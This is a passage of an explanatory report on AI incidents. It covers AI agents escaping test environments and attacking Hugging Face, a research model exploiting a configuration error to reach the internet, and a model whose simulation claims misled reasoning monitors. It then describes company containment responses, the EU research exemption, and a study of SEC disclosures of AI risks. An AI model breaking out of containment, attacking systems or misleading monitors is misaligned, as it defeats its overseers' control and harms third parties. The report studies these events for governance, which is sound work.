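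Under the MIT repository's categories, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as caused by AI, intentional and pre-deployment. It would be intentional because the agents expected to break in as a step towards their goal, although no person intended the harm. "Pre-deployment" is accurate for the models but odd for Hugging Face, whose systems were in normal use. Hoffmann's six mechanisms describe how deployed AI causes harm, so none fits exactly. "AI failure" is the closest match for the agents' actions, and "failure of human oversight" would also apply if OpenAI's staff missed signs of escape, as California alleges.

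The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control, which covers all five break-ins, as a malfunction. The break-ins differ in how well they fit Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit it well because they acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's behavior was closer to a mistake, since it assumed it had permission. Whether Claude Mythos 5 fits depends on whether it in some sense knew that the internet was real. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements might differ from its internal state.

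"System failure" is therefore the right broad label, but it covers a badly sealed test environment, a model trained to be too persistent, and managers who missed warnings. A funder who knew only the label could not tell whether to pay network engineers, alignment researchers, or auditors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The post attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach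 the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The pause is weak evidence that any label given to the incident had an effect, because Astra's abilities might have justified it anyway.

A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the system only shortens the time between the order and the stop, it would have helped little if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

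In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

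Safety cases are less advanced. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and offers only initial guidelines. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, that will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* had reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now check that the test environment is isolated before every test and confirm that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions,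 such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

| Problem addressed | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly configuration errors | Extra network barriers, so that one fault does not open the internet | Checks on isolation before each test |
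| Mainly misaligned behaviour | Alignment techniques at more stages of training; alignment tests before employees use a model | Repair of training tasks that reward cheating; new tests for biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Both | Monitoring, the halt system, pauses, release reviews and safety cases | Real-time blocking, pauses and explicit limits in prompts |

Isolation could move to the last row, since a sealed environment also contains a model that tries to get out. Containment was its main purpose in OpenAI's case, where the agents had to get around the controls. Monitoring serves both purposes less reliably than the table suggests. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

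The measures against misalignment have some experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model without this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This makes flawed training tasks a plausible contributor to the real incidents, though Anthropic does not consider them the only cause. In a replica of the Claude Mythos 5 test, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Better training may have reduced the problem, but tests still need a sealed environment.

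Few cost figures are available. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, so a job that uses 500 processors to run its agents would need about 100 more to monitor them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays" from its new security standards but gives no amount.

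Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and also transferred some researchers. The programme began in April and most teams had finished by early summer, so it is not good evidence that the incidents redirected effort. The company's overhaul of its training environments, which flagged more than 10% of them for problems, also started in April. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked tests run by outside partners. The new rules for those partners are more clearly a response to the incidents. The tests for biased reasoning are the measure most likely to have resulted from the misalignment label, because Anthropic would have had much less reason to create them if it had kept to its July explanation.

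### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

In the EU, whether the tests count as research could matter more than whether the cause is labeled misconfiguration or misalignment. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. If the tests fall under that exclusion, the companies may have had no duty under the Act to prevent these break-ins.

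One argument for exemption is that the companies were testing models before release, and some of the models were internal. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that did most of the damage. There is also a policy argument that developers have to test dangerous abilities before they can guard against them, and heavier duties might discourage thorough tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly narrow, applying the company's legal processes to models deployed externally, and in some cases to models deployed internally where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

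The opposing reading relies on two other parts of the Act. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real companies. This is the weaker argument, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned to test the agents on Hugging Face. Second, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Including development in that duty would mean little if every test before release were exempt.

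That argument works best for models that a company later puts on the market, such as Claude Mythos 5, and is harder to apply to a research model that never goes on sale. Two identical break-ins causing the same harm could therefore have different legal consequences depending on a company's release plans. The exemption leaves other laws in place. California's suit, for example, relies on the state's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not require a court to decide whether an AI model was on the market.

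By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, which was after the attack on Hugging Face but before OpenAI's September escape. It may therefore find the escape easier to penalise, although the attack did more harm.

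## Which harms companies report to investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to describe their important risks in public filings, including risks from AI. Companies must disclose these risks without being asked, whereas the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests. The filings are a rough sign of which AI harms a company's managers and lawyers are thinking about. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues (November 2026), compared the filings with 9,001 AI incidents.

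Companies now routinely warn investors about AI. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise in annual reports, from 4% of companies in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or gave no detail about mitigation.

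### What makes a risk material

A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's securities. A harm to someone else is therefore material only if it could cost the company money. If the developer of the clinic's chatbot were a listed company, the child's illness alone would not oblige it to warn investors about dosing errors, but many lawsuits over such errors might.

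This standard is called financial materiality. Under the alternative, impact materiality, companies also report harms that never cost them anything. European sustainability rules require both, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

American law also gives companies some reason to keep their warnings vague. Investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission that doesn't make another statement misleading, although the SEC can still act. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened is legally riskier. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data.

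### From 9,001 incidents to 1,901

Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository with an OECD monitor that groups news reports into events. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident to one of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, which the study calls risk types. It did the same for passages in the filings that mentioned AI. Of the 7,495 such passages in the filings' risk sections, 2,367 named a harm that AI could cause. The rest dealt with matters such as competition or investment.

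An incident counts as disclosed if a filing by the company names the same type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI in its annual report that January, so the incident counts as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings named no risk of that type, so this incident counts as missed.

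Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no provider or deployer registered with the SEC, and another 329 lacked an annual filing before the incident or a later filing to compare it with. Excluding these left 1,901 incidents.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
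| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The test is easy for companies to pass, since two words in a list can be enough. One model checked 94 incidents from the first row and judged that in 89 of them the filing described the kind of harm that occurred. But in 43 of those 89, the filing made only a general statement that did not concern the same kind of system. The share of incidents that companies usefully warned about is probably well below half.

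### System failures and harms to society

| Kind of incident | Share missed |
|---|---|
| System failures: unreliable systems, false information and attacks on AI systems | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55% to 64% |
| Social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power | 98% |

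Filings thus named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, compared with 2% of social system harms. (The study's "system failures" are broader than usual in one respect, because they include attacks by outsiders.)

The cause of a harm does not explain this pattern very well. The MIT repository classes both fraud and disinformation as misuse, yet companies missed 42% of fraud incidents and 97% of those involving disinformation or surveillance. The two differ more clearly in who gets hurt. Fraud has victims who can complain to the company or a court, whereas disinformation often does a small amount of harm to many people across a society.

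The size of the gap also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the repository's seven domains instead of its 24 subdomains, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. The broader domains group damage to the information ecosystem with ordinary false answers, which companies often mention. The finer version is more convincing, since investors can't learn about harm to Turkish newspapers from a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes. Even when any mention of an AI harm counted, companies missed a larger share of social system harms (33%) than of system failures (20%).

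Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products. Such warnings could leave out risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing a model without telling its customers.

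A few companies may account for part of the difference, however. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and it probably counts only as a provider in most crashes, because the study does not treat private drivers as deployers. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents. It was a deployer in 2018, for example, when its warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. The coding of roles is also less certain than the rest. When a second language model coded a sample, the two models agreed less often about who had deployed a system than about who had provided it.

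Tesla also distorts the early figures. All 36 system failures from 2016 to 2019 that count as disclosed involved Tesla, so they reflect one carmaker's warnings about driver assistance. From 2024 to 2026, Tesla accounted for only 56 of the 307 disclosed failures, and Alphabet for 165.

### What changes after an incident

Companies rarely changed what they told investors about a risk after an incident. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it added the risk afterwards in only 99 of them (9%). When a company had already disclosed the risk and continued to do so, it usually left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk.

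| Response in the 845 incidents disclosed before and after | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Passage unchanged | 378 |
| Passage changed, with nothing new about the risk | 368 |
| More detail about the type of risk | 66 |
| New text naming the technology, product, feature or harm | 23 |
| Company reported the incident itself | 10 |

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta's next quarterly report, filed 13 days after the takeovers began, expanded its warning about AI agents but did not mention the hack.

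*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reached much the same result with a stricter test, which looked for individual events rather than types of risk. The study searched for 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the filings of 21 companies, using filings from the 12 months after each incident. The companies described four of the incidents specifically and reported a legal consequence of three others. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same type of technology or harm.

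Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use for material cyberattacks. The examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and the loss of access to an essential outside model. These would all hurt the company's own business, but none is misuse, so a rule that closely followed them might do little for the victims of a scam.

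### Misuse without a named company

The MIT domain "malicious actors and misuse" made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the study could compare with filings. The records named no provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. One possible explanation is that labeling an incident as misuse draws attention away from the developer, because people stop asking who made the tool once they have a criminal to blame.

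Under the study's codebook, the language model must look for the provider and the deployer separately, whatever the type of risk. If an article names the company whose software a fraudster used to clone a voice, that company should be recorded as the provider even though the incident is misuse. The coding rules therefore don't explain the missing provider information, which is absent from the records and mostly absent from the press reports behind them.

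Journalists may leave out the developer's name because nobody knows it. Nobody can tell from a cloned voice on the telephone which program produced it, and the fraudster is unlikely to say. But journalists may also not ask, because the story already seems complete with the fraudster. In that case, the developer would go unnamed because the harm was attributed to misuse, even before any researcher coded the incident. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Misuse cases lack a named provider or deployer 45% of the time, while Chincholikar and Chawla found that 29% of incidents of all kinds in their database named only generic or individual actors. This is consistent with names being unusually scarce in misuse cases, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different databases and definitions.

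Missing names explain only part of the shortfall. The other 2,122 misuse incidents include a name, but the study matched only about 150 of them (7%). If the 1,706 incidents without a name had included one, and the study had matched 7% of those too, misuse would have made up about 14% of the compared incidents, still far below 43%.

Much of the remaining gap probably exists because some companies don't have to file. The study covers only SEC registrants, so it excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet. It also excludes TikTok, Anthropic and X, which have the next most incidents among companies outside the sample. Some of the named providers and deployers may also be public bodies or individuals. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues want to reverse changes made by a 2012 law that let large private companies avoid public reporting. That would make some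 of the missing developers report, but it would not help where nobody can identify the tool.

One label in the codebook could support a more precise analysis. For each incident, the language model classified the harm as coming from the provider's intended use or from misuse, and the misuser as the deployer, a user or a third party. The definitions follow the EU's AI Act, so "misuse" includes use beyond the intended scope, even without malice. The clinic's overdose would probably count as misuse by the deployer, although its risk type would be false information or overreliance.

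*Whose Risks Count?* gives no totals for this label. It says only that in most fraud incidents a user or third party had misused the system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. But the published dataset has columns for the label, so other researchers could combine it with the risk types. They could then get a first rough count of beyond-scope use by counting the incidents that are misuse under the EU definition but fall outside the "malicious actors" domain.

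### Whether companies disclose what they might pay for

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. An injured driver can sue and a customer can leave, but no individual can easily claim compensation for a weaker press. Fraud fits this account fairly well, because victims often cannot recover their losses from the platform that carried the scam, since US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

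Several results support the explanation. The gap between system failures and social system harms appears within the same companies, so it does not arise merely because some companies disclose more than others. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Chance does not explain the gap either, because when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of social system harms appeared to have been disclosed beforehand, compared with 1% in the actual data. The seven cases that Chincholikar and Chawla found also mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying and selling business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company.

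The explanation works less well for other harms. People can sue over discrimination and, in the EU, claim compensation for privacy breaches, yet companies disclosed fewer than half of these incidents. Workers hurt by Amazon's robots can also make claims. Allmendinger and colleagues reply that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. But Alphabet is very large too, and many of the system failures it had warned about were minor.

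The timing of disclosures is a bigger problem for the idea that companies respond mainly to their own liabilities. The researchers counted 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. If liability were the main reason, companies' own incidents should have mattered more. Companies seem instead to have added AI warnings when other companies did. Fear of new regulation could have contributed, since the EU and the US government were both acting on AI at the time.

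Documents written for a different audience offer another check. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face. Model cards aren't securities filings, so investors' concerns should matter much less. Yet their writers also concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find it hard to foresee what people will do with a model. (The comparison is not fully independent, because Daniele Quercia co-wrote both studies.)

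The most likely explanation combines the two. Developers notice faults in their own products more easily than harms that depend on other people, and the prospect of paying gives them another reason to report some of those faults. A direct test would need data on fines, lawsuits and losses for each incident, which the study does not have.

The study's dependence on language models is a smaller concern. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. But the second model used to check the main model's work was also a Claude model, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. The skew of press reports towards large companies probably matters more, since five companies account for 76% of the incidents compared.

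### Attention is not spending

A disclosure shows that a company or its lawyers thought a risk was worth mentioning to investors. It doesn't show how much the company spends on reducing that risk. A company can mention AI risks without funding any tests, or spend heavily on preventing fraud without mentioning fraud at all.

Public disclosure can change behaviour. Injuries at American mines fell after a law required operators to include their safety records in financial reports. Readers could compare those records between mines, whereas most AI disclosures are general warnings. Cybersecurity may be a closer precedent. SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings regardless of their own risk, after which companies' warnings were less closely associated with later breaches.

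Some companies did act after AI incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to the filings.

The filings sometimes mention spending, but not in enough detail to trace it. In its passage on the Gemini incident, Alphabet told investors that it had devoted significant resources to developing and testing its products and would continue to do so. It gave no amount and did not break the spending down by cause, such as misuse or unreliable output.
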